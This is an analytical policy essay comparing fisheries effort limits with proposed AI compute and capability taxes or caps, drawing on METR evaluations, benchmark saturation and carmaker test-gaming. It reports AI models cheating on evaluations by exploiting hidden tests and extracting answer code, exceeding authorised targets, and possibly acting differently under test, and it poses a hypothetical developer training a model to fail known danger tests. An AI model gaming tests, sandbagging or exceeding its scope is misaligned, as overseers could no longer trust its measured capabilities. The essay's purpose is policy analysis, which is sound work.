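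In the last years of this system, the fleet landed its whole limit, about 43 million pounds, in those few days, according to EDF's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*. The fleet was catching in three days what once took 125, or fishing about 40 times as fast. Much of the increase came from new boats rather than better ones, since the rules did not limit their number. The short season also made the catch limit harder to enforce. At 14 million pounds a day, closing a few hours late meant catching a million pounds or more over the limit, and Kotlarov reports that the fleet regularly exceeded it.

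The race to fish was also dangerous. Canada's halibut season shrank from 60 days to six in about ten years. A member of the International Pacific Halibut Commission told Canada's parliament that a storm during one opening, in about 1987, sank nine boats and killed three people (testimony published by openparliament.ca). He thought the losses had helped push Canada towards quotas.

Alaska switched in 1995 to individual fishing quotas, which gave each eligible owner a share of the total catch to use at any time in a season of about eight months. Owners could no longer get a larger share by arriving first. After the first year the IPHC (1995) reported less waste, calmer fishing and higher prices for fishermen and processors. The smallest harvest in 11 years may have caused some of the price rise, though Kotlarov cites later economic studies that also credit the quotas. The quotas moved income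 from processors to fishermen, and some researchers blame them in part for the decline of remote fishing communities.

### Prawn boats and their nets

Australia's northern prawn fishery is a purer test because its managers relied for decades on limiting inputs. From the mid-1980s they restricted each boat's hull size and engine power. Owners responded during the 1990s by towing longer nets, which the rules did not yet restrict.

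Kompas, Che and Grafton (2004), in *Technical efficiency effects of input controls*, studied how such controls affected the boats that catch banana prawns. They used 853 yearly records from 138 boats between 1990 and 2000 to estimate a production frontier, the largest catch a boat could expect from its engine, nets, crew and days at sea, after allowing for luck such as the weather. A boat's technical efficiency is its actual catch as a share of that maximum. The average fell from 75.1% in 1994 to 68.2% in 2000. Boats with bigger hulls and engines were more efficient, and those with longer nets were less so, as one would expect if the rules had pushed owners into a bad mix of equipment.

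The study had no unregulated fleet for comparison, so it cannot rule out other causes of the decline. But the boats' nets grew as their hulls and engines shrank, which is hard to explain without the rules.

The managers tried to keep up by tightening the limits and adding new ones. In 1987 they made boats tow two nets instead of four, but fishing power was back to its earlier level within four years. They closed the fishery for parts of the year, banned trawling for tiger prawns in daylight and bought out boats. In 2000 they stopped limiting hulls and engines and limited the length of nets instead. They cut that length by 25% in 2002 and by another 25% in 2005. Kompas and colleagues expected owners to respond to the switch by going back to bigger boats and engines, which would force still deeper cuts in nets.

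By 2002 the fleet fished 45% fewer days than in 1998, probably because of both the new rules and falling prawn prices. Kompas and colleagues calculated that if fishing power grew at its earlier rate again, effective fishing would return to its 1998 level in less than nine years, even if owners adapted in no other way. The fishery did not collapse, but the fleet shrank from more than 250 boats at one time to 52 in 2007–08. Repeatedly tightening the limits can work if managers are willing to keep doing it, but it left this fleet with little profit for years.

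### How fast fishing power grows

Fisheries scientists call the steady rise in what a boat can catch technological creep, or effort creep. Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed more than 50 studies in 2019 and found that devices such as GPS, fish finders and acoustic cameras had raised boats' catching power by an average of 2% a year, according to SeafoodSource's *Technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years pressuring stocks*. At that rate, the same number of boats has twice the catching power after 35 years. Pauly told UBC, his university, that most scientists who advise on fishing policy count only boats or days and ignore this growth.

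*Technological development in fisheries management*, another review, gives a higher estimate of 3.2% a year. Fishing power in the northern prawn fishery grew by more than 6.7% a year from 1970 to 1998, though Kompas and colleagues used only 2 to 2.4% a year when they adjusted their economic model of the fishery. If managers assumed 2% a year and fishing power actually grew by 6.7%, after ten years the fleet would be fishing 57% harder than they thought.

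The table shows what each rate means for a regulator who has just cut effort, or compute, by 45%. The last two rows use the previous section's estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls.

| | Yearly growth in what one unit achieves | Yearly cut needed to stand still | Time until growth cancels a 45% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing power, average of over 50 studies | 2% | 2% | 30 years |
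| Fishing power, the other review | 3.2% | 3% | 19 years |
| Fishing power, northern prawns, 1970–98 | 6.7% | 6% | 9 years |
| AI training, lower estimate | threefold | 67% | 6.5 months |
| AI training, higher estimate | sixfold | 83% | 4 months |

Fisheries managers can roughly keep up with gains in fishing efficiency by reviewing the rules every few years. If an AI regulator took a year to agree on a 45% cut in compute, better methods would already have cancelled it out.

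### Boats that could not adapt

Boat owners cannot always easily replace a restricted input with an unrestricted one. *Input Controls in a Fishery* (Dupont 1990) uses a 1982 survey of 245 salmon boats of four types in British Columbia, where the government had capped each boat's tonnage since 1971. Its key measure is the elasticity of intensity, the percentage change in an unrestricted input when the restricted one rises by 1%. A negative figure means that owners use one input in place of the other.

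Owners of seine boats, which surround schools of fish with a net, would use about 4% more gear if their tonnage were cut by 10% (an elasticity of −0.425). This estimate is rough because the sample had only 21 seine boats. Trollers, which drag baited lines, showed a similar pattern. Among the other two types, smaller boats used less gear, fuel and labour, so the tonnage cap seemed to work, but those types landed only 38% of the salmon.

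Dupont (1989) estimated in *Rent Dissipation in Restricted Access Fisheries* that the 245 boats could have earned C$4.4 million instead of C$1.1 million if their owners had been free to choose the size of boat. But across the whole fleet, substitution was the smallest of three problems. The fleet lost C$38.7 million in 1982, and removing about 1,000 surplus boats would have turned that into a gain of C$14.1 million. Letting the remaining boats choose their size would have added about C$21 million. A fleet made up only of seine boats, the most efficient type, would have gained C$69.4 million. Dupont concluded that the government had focused on the wrong problem.

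These figures measure wasted money rather than extra fish caught, because officials set the total salmon catch separately. But they show that a limit on an input can constrain some firms much more than others. Similarly, a compute cap might constrain a developer that has no better methods but barely affect one that does. The cap would then favour the developers best at getting around it, who may not be the safest.

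### Selling days at a price

The Vessel Day Scheme, in the tropical Pacific, has done better than most limits on effort. Eight island countries, the Parties to the Nauru Agreement, began running it in 2007. They set a yearly total of fishing days in their waters for purse seiners, which encircle schools of tuna with a large net, and each country sells its share of the days to boat owners. The minimum price was $5,000 a day in 2012 and later rose to $8,000. The countries' income from access to their waters rose from about $60 million in 2010 to around $500 million a year. Skipjack, the main catch, has not been classified as overfished.

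Selling the days changes who gains from creep. Suppose a day's tuna is worth $45,000 and the owner's other costs are $33,000, so the owner would pay up to $12,000 for a day. If better sonar raises the catch by 10%, the day becomes worth $16,500. A government that auctions days collects much of that gain, and the rising price is a sign that each day now catches more. It is an unclear sign, because tuna and fuel prices also affect the price of a day. A higher price also does not save any fish unless governments sell fewer days.

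The scheme has other advantages. It charges boats longer than 80 metres one and a half days for each day they fish, which closes off one obvious way around the limit, using bigger boats. Crews fishing around floating devices that attract tuna can usually set the net only once a day, so a limit on days is also roughly a limit on hauls. The eight governments control some of the richest tuna grounds in the world, so owners who dislike the price have few equally good places to fish. Owners have still found ways to lower the bill, for example by reporting days at sea as non-fishing days, which cost nothing.

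### Counting the fish instead

Economists mostly recommend limiting the catch and dividing it into individual transferable quotas, which boat owners can buy and sell. An owner with a quota profits from better technology only by catching the same amount of fish more cheaply, so improvements in technology no longer threaten the stock. Trading also moves quota towards the boats with the lowest costs.

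Limiting the catch can work better than limiting effort even without creep in fishing power. Kompas and colleagues simulated 50 years of tiger prawn fishing under each kind of limit, assuming that fishing power stayed constant. Expected profit was A$328 million under a catch limit and A$316 million under an effort limit. Profit also varied less under the catch limit, with a standard deviation of A$21 million compared with A$79 million. The catch limit did better because the catch per day was less predictable than the stock. An effort limit would do better in a fishery where the stock was less predictable than the catch per day.

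Quotas cause problems too. An owner whose quota covers ten tonnes wants those to be the ten most valuable tonnes, so the crew may throw small or damaged fish overboard, usually dead. This practice, called high-grading, does not appear in landing records. Owners can also under-report their catch, land it at night or record it as another species. Kompas and colleagues acknowledge that high-grading wastes fish but argue that managers can estimate the waste and lower the quota to match. They add that the amount wasted depends on prices and costs and, unlike effort creep, does not keep growing.

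A quota also fails if the limit is too high to restrain fishing, even when the system runs properly. In Australia's south-east trawl fishery, boats caught as little as 30% of the limit for some species between 1992 and 2005, including several that were overfished.

A tax on landed fish would share some of these faults. Dupont notes that the right rate would change every year with the stock, that a tax would encourage illegal landings, and that taxes are politically unpopular, especially among fishermen.

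### What carries over to AI limits

Developers have at least as many substitutes for training compute as prawn boats had for engines, including better data and more compute for each answer. Ord's rule of thumb, that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training compute, fits the same formula as the fishing gear. Under that rule, a developer could offset a 30% cut in training compute by using about 66% more compute for each answer.

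Regulators who limited training compute would probably also want to keep adding rules, first for inference, then synthetic data, then distillation. MIRI's proposed ban on research into more efficient training goes further, since it targets the source of creep. The closest fisheries equivalent is a rule that keeps new equipment off boats. But a better training method may be a few lines of code, which is harder for inspectors to detect than a longer net.

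If governments capped the total compute that all developers could use and let anyone draw on it until it ran out, developers would rush to train first and would have reason to put off safety tests, much as boats sailed into storms during the halibut season. Dividing the total into permits would remove that race, but developers would still compete to have the best model. A halibut boat owner with a quota loses nothing when a rival fishes first, whereas an AI developer may lose most of its customers to a rival that gets ahead.

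Auctioning permits, as with the Pacific tuna days, would at least let a government collect part of the gain when algorithms improve. Officials might also infer from rising bids that each operation had become more valuable and the cap looser. But bids would rise for commercial reasons too, and developers can move training runs abroad more easily than tuna boats can move to another ocean.

### Where the comparison breaks down

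AI training becomes more efficient so much faster than fishing does that it changes what regulators can do. Fisheries managers can estimate effort creep after the fact because it is slow and they have decades of records. *Longline and purse seine CPUE effort creep in tuna stock assessments*, a paper for the commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific, supports using a constant yearly rate when nothing better is available. It also cites research on patents which found that the fastest-improving technologies nearly always depend heavily on software. AI training relies on software throughout, and estimates of its progress disagree by far more than estimates of fishing power do.

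Scarcity also limits overfishing to some extent, because boats catch less per day as fish become scarce and some stop going out. AI development has no similar limit, and more capable models may make the next ones cheaper to develop. Depleted stocks can also often recover. Kotlarov describes halibut rebounding quickly after the United States closed its waters to foreign fleets in 1976. Recovery is not certain, however. Canada's Atlantic fisheries collapsed, and the government spent more than C$3 billion on adjustment programmes in the 1990s. But a manager who sets a limit slightly too high can usually correct it the next year, while a government that lets a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model cannot get them back.

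AI is easier to regulate than fishing in one respect, the number of parties involved. Only a few dozen companies train the largest models, while more than 4,500 boats fished for salmon in British Columbia in 1982.

It is less clear what officials could measure at those companies. When limits on fishing days failed, fisheries regulators could limit the catch instead, which inspectors can weigh and which is nearly the same thing as the harm. Scientists could then check the stock each year and adjust the limit. But the harm from AI may come all at once, or from a model that its developer has used only in private, and years without a disaster are weak evidence of how likely one is. If AI regulators stopped counting computing operations, the closest thing to the harm they could measure would be what a model can do in tests, which is still only a proxy.

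## Tested capability as the measure

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, often in a dangerous field such as cyberattacks or biology. Governments could base a tax or cap on the results of these tests instead of on the compute a developer uses. Companies and researchers already report capability in several forms, and a tax would work differently for each.

### Scores, indices, horizons and thresholds

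A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of problems that a model solves. Benchmarks vary in difficulty, so 60% on one may be more impressive than 90% on another. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number, as does the score Ho and colleagues built from 38 tests. According to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's in-house version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

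METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports capability as a length of time. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model should complete half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

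p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long a model can work on its own, although people often read it that way.

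Developers also set pass-or-fail thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are their own rules on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has levels called High and Critical in several fields, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but none as High in AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

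### What tests catch and compute misses

Tests measure the result of training, so their scores reflect gains from better algorithms, better data and distillation. A tax on capability would have been about the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3, despite the gap in their training compute.

Recent evidence from Anthropic shows that a compute measure could miss much of the improvement in AI models. METR spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A cap on training compute based on the old rate of progress would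 have become too loose even if every developer had complied with it.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, though it considers that figure very uncertain. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

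Tested capability is also fewer steps from harm than compute is. In the earlier illustration, with a correlation of 0.8 at each step, compute explained about 26% of the variation in risk. A test score is linked to risk in two such steps, through the model's true capability, so it would explain about 41%.

Risk also depends on things that capability tests leave out, including who can get the model's weights and how the model behaves. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is the company's own test, but if the result holds up, a capability tax would charge more for the better-behaved model. METR thinks limited capability still does more than behaviour to prevent catastrophic loss of control of current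 models, but expects behaviour to matter more as models improve. A capability tax may therefore track risk less accurately as models become more dangerous.

### Why a doubling has to mean something

A per-unit tax needs units that do roughly equal harm, as the tonnes of waste from the dye works did. Benchmark scores have no such units. A model that goes from 40% to 80% on a test has not become twice as dangerous, and the same improvement might only take it from 10% to 15% on a harder test.

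An index adds another problem because its zero is arbitrary. If two models score 140 and 150, a tax proportional to the score is 7% higher for the second model. Epoch AI could subtract 100 from every score without changing the gaps between models, but the tax would then be 25% higher for the second model.

METR's horizon looks more promising because hours have a real zero, but a tenfold increase doesn't always represent the same advance. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

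The size of the tax depends heavily on the scale used to measure capability. Naam describes a rule of thumb that METR's time horizon at 80% success doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year. A tax proportional to the horizon would also grow about sevenfold, while one proportional to the index would rise about 9% from a score of 150. Nobody has evidence that harm grows at either rate.

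Harm also depends on how often an attacker can try. On METR's curve with β at 1, a model with a five-hour horizon completes a 40-hour task about one time in nine. An attacker who tried ten times would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent, but they are not. GPT-5, whose horizon was two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, and failed every time on another third. Two models with the same horizon could therefore give an attacker very different chances over repeated attempts.

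METR's tasks also contain almost no biology, so a tax on its time horizon would barely reflect whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A government could tax ability in each dangerous field separately, but it would then have to estimate how much harm each level of ability does in each field, which amounts to estimating risk.

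### Three tax bills for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows a problem that a tax on horizons could face. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

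METR (2026) calculated the horizon using three ways of scoring these attempts. The last column applies a hypothetical tax of $1 million per hour of horizon.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | $11.3 million |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | $71 million |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over $270 million |

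The highest bill is about 24 times the lowest. Under the middle rule alone, the confidence interval runs from $13 million to $11.4 billion. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The scoring rule changes which model ranks higher. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that, at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

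Neither counting cheating as failure nor counting it as success suits a tax on danger. The first lowers the bill for a model that is good at breaking rules, a worrying ability in itself, and the second credits the model with long tasks it never did. METR also believes that a task's instructions and wording affect how often a model cheats, so officials could change a developer's bill by rewording them.

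### When the score changes and the model does not

When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements. Both changes were ordinary improvements to a research tool, but under a tax based on these horizons, each would have led to refunds and new bills.

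The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks the calculation to allow for this. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals normally differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. Allowing for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much better at showing how fast capability is growing than how capable one model is. A government could use the growth rate to decide how quickly to lower a compute cap, but not to work out what a particular developer owes in tax.

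Testers also have to choose a harness, the software that connects a model to its task and manages its tools and memory. METR chooses among several, including Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex. If a tax is meant to reflect what users can do with a model, the developer's own harness seems the right one, because users have access to it too. A single standard harness is fairer for comparing developers.

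Even scores on the same benchmark can come from different test conditions. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the two models ran at different reasoning settings, and that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's 113. Readers can allow for such differences, but a tax law would have to specify the reasoning setting. It would also have to specify how much compute a fair test allows, since using more compute for each answer often improves the answer.

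### Running out of hard enough tests

Once the best models solve nearly everything on a benchmark, it is saturated and can no longer distinguish between them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports on 37 benchmarks of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, while the earlier GPT-5.5 did so on four. The researchers could only place GPT-6 Astra's time horizon, the length of tasks it can do this way, between 8 minutes and an hour. Under a tax based on benchmark scores, a developer whose model already scores 98% would owe almost nothing more for a successor, however dangerous.

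METR's original tests also became too short for the strongest models. Most of the tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and by May METR was warning that its estimates of how long a task models could finish were unreliable above 16 hours. On 20 November it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few people have done the tasks. Longer tasks are harder to check against people, so the measure becomes less reliable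 as models improve.

The update also included a few tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models most easily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and most benchmarks consist of such problems.

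Test scores may exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two that lead its index. Naam compares the time horizons predicted from the index, meaning the length of task a model can complete, with records of real tasks inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, he finds real horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the predictions are 33 and 41 times higher. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person new to the project, and someone who knows the work may be up to ten times faster.

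The benchmarks can still be useful for measuring danger. Someone attacking a computer system usually finds out quickly whether the attack worked, so hacking resembles the checkable tasks on which models do best. Benchmarks may therefore be a fair guide to how well a model could break into a company, even if they overstate how well it could run a research programme.

### Where a rough measurement is enough

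A cap or licence needs a less precise measure of capability than a tax does, because officials have to decide only whether a model is above a set level. Under a licence, a developer could release a model above that level only if it met conditions such as strong safeguards. Under a cap, it could not release such a model, or perhaps even train one.

Suppose the threshold is a horizon of 100 hours and measurements can be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a true horizon of 10 hours might be measured at 23, and one with a true horizon of 1,000 hours might be measured at 435, but officials would still classify both correctly. Only models with true horizons between about 43 and 230 hours could end up on the wrong side. A tax proportional to the measured horizon would charge the wrong amount for every mismeasured model, including those at 10 and 1,000 hours.

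METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but other benchmark scores and the long-term trend convinced it that the model was not far beyond its rivals. METR therefore judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

Leading models eventually come close to the threshold, and a measurement error then means acting too early or too late. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 amounts to about four months, and the 24-fold range for GPT-5.6 Sol amounts to about sixteen.

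Thresholds can also be open to dispute. Anthropic has set one at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. In November METR estimated a speed-up of about two, which is right at the threshold, with a range extending well above and below it. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the threshold "has already been crossed". An official deciding on a licence would need a rule for such cases, and that rule would probably affect the decision more than the test would.

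A government could also charge a fixed fee for every model above a capability threshold. That would avoid the problem of scale, but it would give developers a strong reason to stop just below the threshold and no further reason to hold back once they had crossed it. This may be acceptable where harm rises sharply at a known level of capability, but it would be a poor design where harm rises gradually.

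### Testing a model that already exists

A developer learns what a model can do only by testing it, and the earliest it can do so is partway through training. METR's evaluations usually take one to two weeks and involve about 1,000 runs. During that time, thieves could steal the model, or employees could already be using it. A cap on capability therefore works best as a limit on release or use. To stop a model from being trained at all, officials would have to predict its capability, and the obvious basis for that prediction is compute.

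The result also depends on how hard the testers try. METR first experiments on a small set of practice tasks to find a suitable harness and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. Testers who skip this work will underestimate the model. Even careful testing shows only what a model can do with the tools available at the time, and someone may later write better ones. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

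Another difficulty is that a tax authority would have to test every taxable model. METR says it cannot promise to test every important model, which is reasonable for a small nonprofit, and in May 2026 it had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

A regulator that taxed or capped models by tested capability would need a legal right to test them. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outside evaluators still depend on company policies for access. At Anthropic, METR saw data on three unreleased models that were better than anything the public could use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI required its lawyers and communications staff to approve METR's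 post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If the evidence stayed secret, a developer could hardly appeal against a tax bill, and the public could hardly trust it.

### Capability in European law

The EU's AI Act is the main law that already uses capability as the measure. Exceeding its compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities". Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate models that needed little compute but are unusually capable.

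A developer above the threshold can rebut the presumption with evidence of what its model can do, but the law firm DLA Piper points out that this can be difficult. The developer bears the burden of proof and may have to show that certain abilities have not emerged and will not emerge later. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one.

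Under the Act, the Commission compares a model's capabilities with those of "the most advanced models". It has wide discretion in doing so, and there is no set score that a model must reach. Officials can therefore use whatever tests still separate the leading models, which avoids the problem of saturated benchmarks. But the standard rises as the leading models improve, so a dangerous ability may stop counting once it is common. A tax tied to the largest recent training run has the same weakness.

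The European Commission has published studies by outside experts on how to make these comparisons, alongside the one on compute by Erben and colleagues. One proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, and another examines what safety benchmarks can contribute. A third considers using a model's reach, which neither compute nor tests measure, as a criterion for systemic risk.

Modified models show most clearly why the Commission might need capability tests. DLA Piper has seen institutions quickly change what open-weight models could do by fine-tuning them with far less than a third of the original training compute and without especially large data sets. A third is the Commission's usual cut-off for treating a modified model as new, so a compute count would treat the original and fine-tuned versions as the same model. Testing the model before and after fine-tuning would show the difference.

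## How developers could lower the measure without lowering the risk

A developer taxed on a model's test score can lower its bill by making the model less dangerous or by keeping the test from detecting the danger. The second is gaming, which means lowering the measured quantity without lowering the harm.

### Gaming, slippage and evasion

Slippage can happen without any intent to avoid tax, since developers adopt better training algorithms whether or not a government taxes compute. In gaming, a developer deliberately targets the measure. For example, it might train its model to refuse the questions in an official bioweapons test as officials word them but still answer rephrased versions. If the developer secretly sent officials a different model from the one it sells, that would be evasion, because it would break the law.

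Officials can respond to slippage by tightening a cap, to gaming by rewriting the rules, and to evasion by prosecuting. But it is often hard to tell slippage from gaming without knowing the developer's motive. A developer may move work from training to inference to save tax, or because inference gives better results, and its compute records would look the same either way.

### Why one measured task crowds out the others

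The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a version of this problem in monetary policy. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) gives the usual wording of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show how rewarding the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. Their best-known example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Teachers may then spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity or creative thinking. If a teacher finds an hour of either kind of teaching equally tiring, even a small bonus for test scores gives the teacher a reason to spend every hour on test skills. With a fixed salary, the teacher has no financial reason to prefer one to the other and may be willing to divide the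 time as the school asks. If the school needs both, the fixed salary can be the better contract, even though test scores are objective and teachers respond strongly to pay.

The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on any other task that competes with it for a worker's attention. This matters less if the tasks do not compete. An AI developer that can easily hire more engineers could reduce its tax bill without taking anyone off safety work, but one that is short of good engineers could not.

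In a hypothetical example, a government charges a developer $5 million for each point its model scores on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The developer has three options. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Option | Cost | Tax saved | Harm avoided | Developer's net gain | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen users and guard the weights | 12 | 0 | 30 | −12 | 18 |
| Remove dangerous material from the training data | 15 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
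| Train the model to fail the known test questions | 2 | 20 | 0 | 18 | −2 |

The developer profits most from training the model to fail, the only option that leaves society worse off. The tax saving is not a gain to society because the treasury loses what the developer saves. A tax on the harm itself would make the first option the most profitable and the third a waste of $2 million.

### What carmakers did to the fuel test

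For about a decade, European carmakers had to advertise fuel consumption figures from a standard laboratory test, but no European carbon rule or tax depended on the results. In 2007 the European Union announced limits on each carmaker's average carbon emissions, calculated from the same test. Several countries also began to base car taxes on the test results. No carmaker met the EU limit when it was announced, and the average fine would have been €1,250 per car if carmakers had changed nothing.

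Reynaert and Sallee checked the official ratings against fuel-card records from more than 250,000 drivers in the Netherlands. They divided the litres each driver bought by the distance driven since the last fill-up. Cars released between 1998 and 2006 used roughly 12% to 20% more fuel on the road than in the test, and cars released in 2014 used almost 55% more. They calculate that about 65% of the improvement in official fuel economy since the policy began was false.

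Carmakers removed optional equipment and side mirrors from the cars they submitted for testing, taped over seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to the exact sequence of speeds in the test. Much of this may have been legal, because the rules did not expressly forbid modifying the cars. The carmakers paid for the test facilities, so the facilities had little reason to object.

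The EU limits applied to every carmaker at once, so the study has no unaffected group for comparison. The timing is still persuasive, and the rise remains large, at about 41 percentage points after allowing for factors such as the model, the season and the distance driven, and about 34 after also allowing for the age of the car. Gaming also seems to have been widespread, because the gap grew at all ten large brands in the study while the spread between individual cars hardly changed. In principle, regulators could have corrected most of an error like that by adding a fixed percentage to every rating, as with the old American fuel test, but they could not have done so in advance because the percentage kept growing.

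Car buyers may have gained from the gaming. They chose cars based on false information, but carmakers saved money on complying with the rules and passed some of it on in lower prices. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers gained about ten times as much from lower prices as they lost from choosing the wrong car. The cost fell on everyone affected by the extra carbon, and Reynaert and Sallee put it at $1.2 billion a year across Europe, assuming $40 a ton. So a regulator cannot rely on customers to complain about gaming. An AI developer's customers would similarly get a cheaper or more capable model, while outsiders would carry the risk.

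The limits also roughly tripled what a single carmaker could gain by gaming them while its rivals stayed honest. A careful AI developer might face the same pressure to cheat once a tax made cheating its rivals' cheapest way to cut costs.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. This was evasion, because the law banned such software. *Mind the Gap 2016* (2016), a report from the campaign group Transport & Environment, describes evidence that some cars detected fuel and carbon tests too. But it blames most of the growing gap between test and real-world fuel use on carmakers' use of loose test rules, which the group estimates accounted for 5 percentage points of the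 gap in 2002 and 24 in 2014.

The EU narrowed the gap between official and on-road emissions by bringing in a more realistic test from 2017. According to Clean Energy Wire (2024), the gap was only 8% in 2018. By 2022, official emissions had fallen by 7.3% but on-road emissions by only 2.3%, which implies that the gap had widened to about 14%.

### Cars just past a tax step

Steps in a tax schedule encourage more precise gaming. The US Gas Guzzler Tax charges carmakers nothing for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more, $1,000 for one rated just below that, and more in further steps for less efficient cars. Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found in *Car notches* that carmakers adjusted their ratings precisely enough to land on the favourable side of these steps. They found the same with the official fuel-economy labels, where a small improvement can raise the figure buyers see.

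These cars may really have used a little less fuel, but the reward was out of proportion to the saving. Over 150,000 miles, a car that gets 22.5 miles per gallon uses about 30 gallons less than one that gets 22.4. The carmaker saves $1,000 in tax, or about $34 for each gallon of fuel saved.

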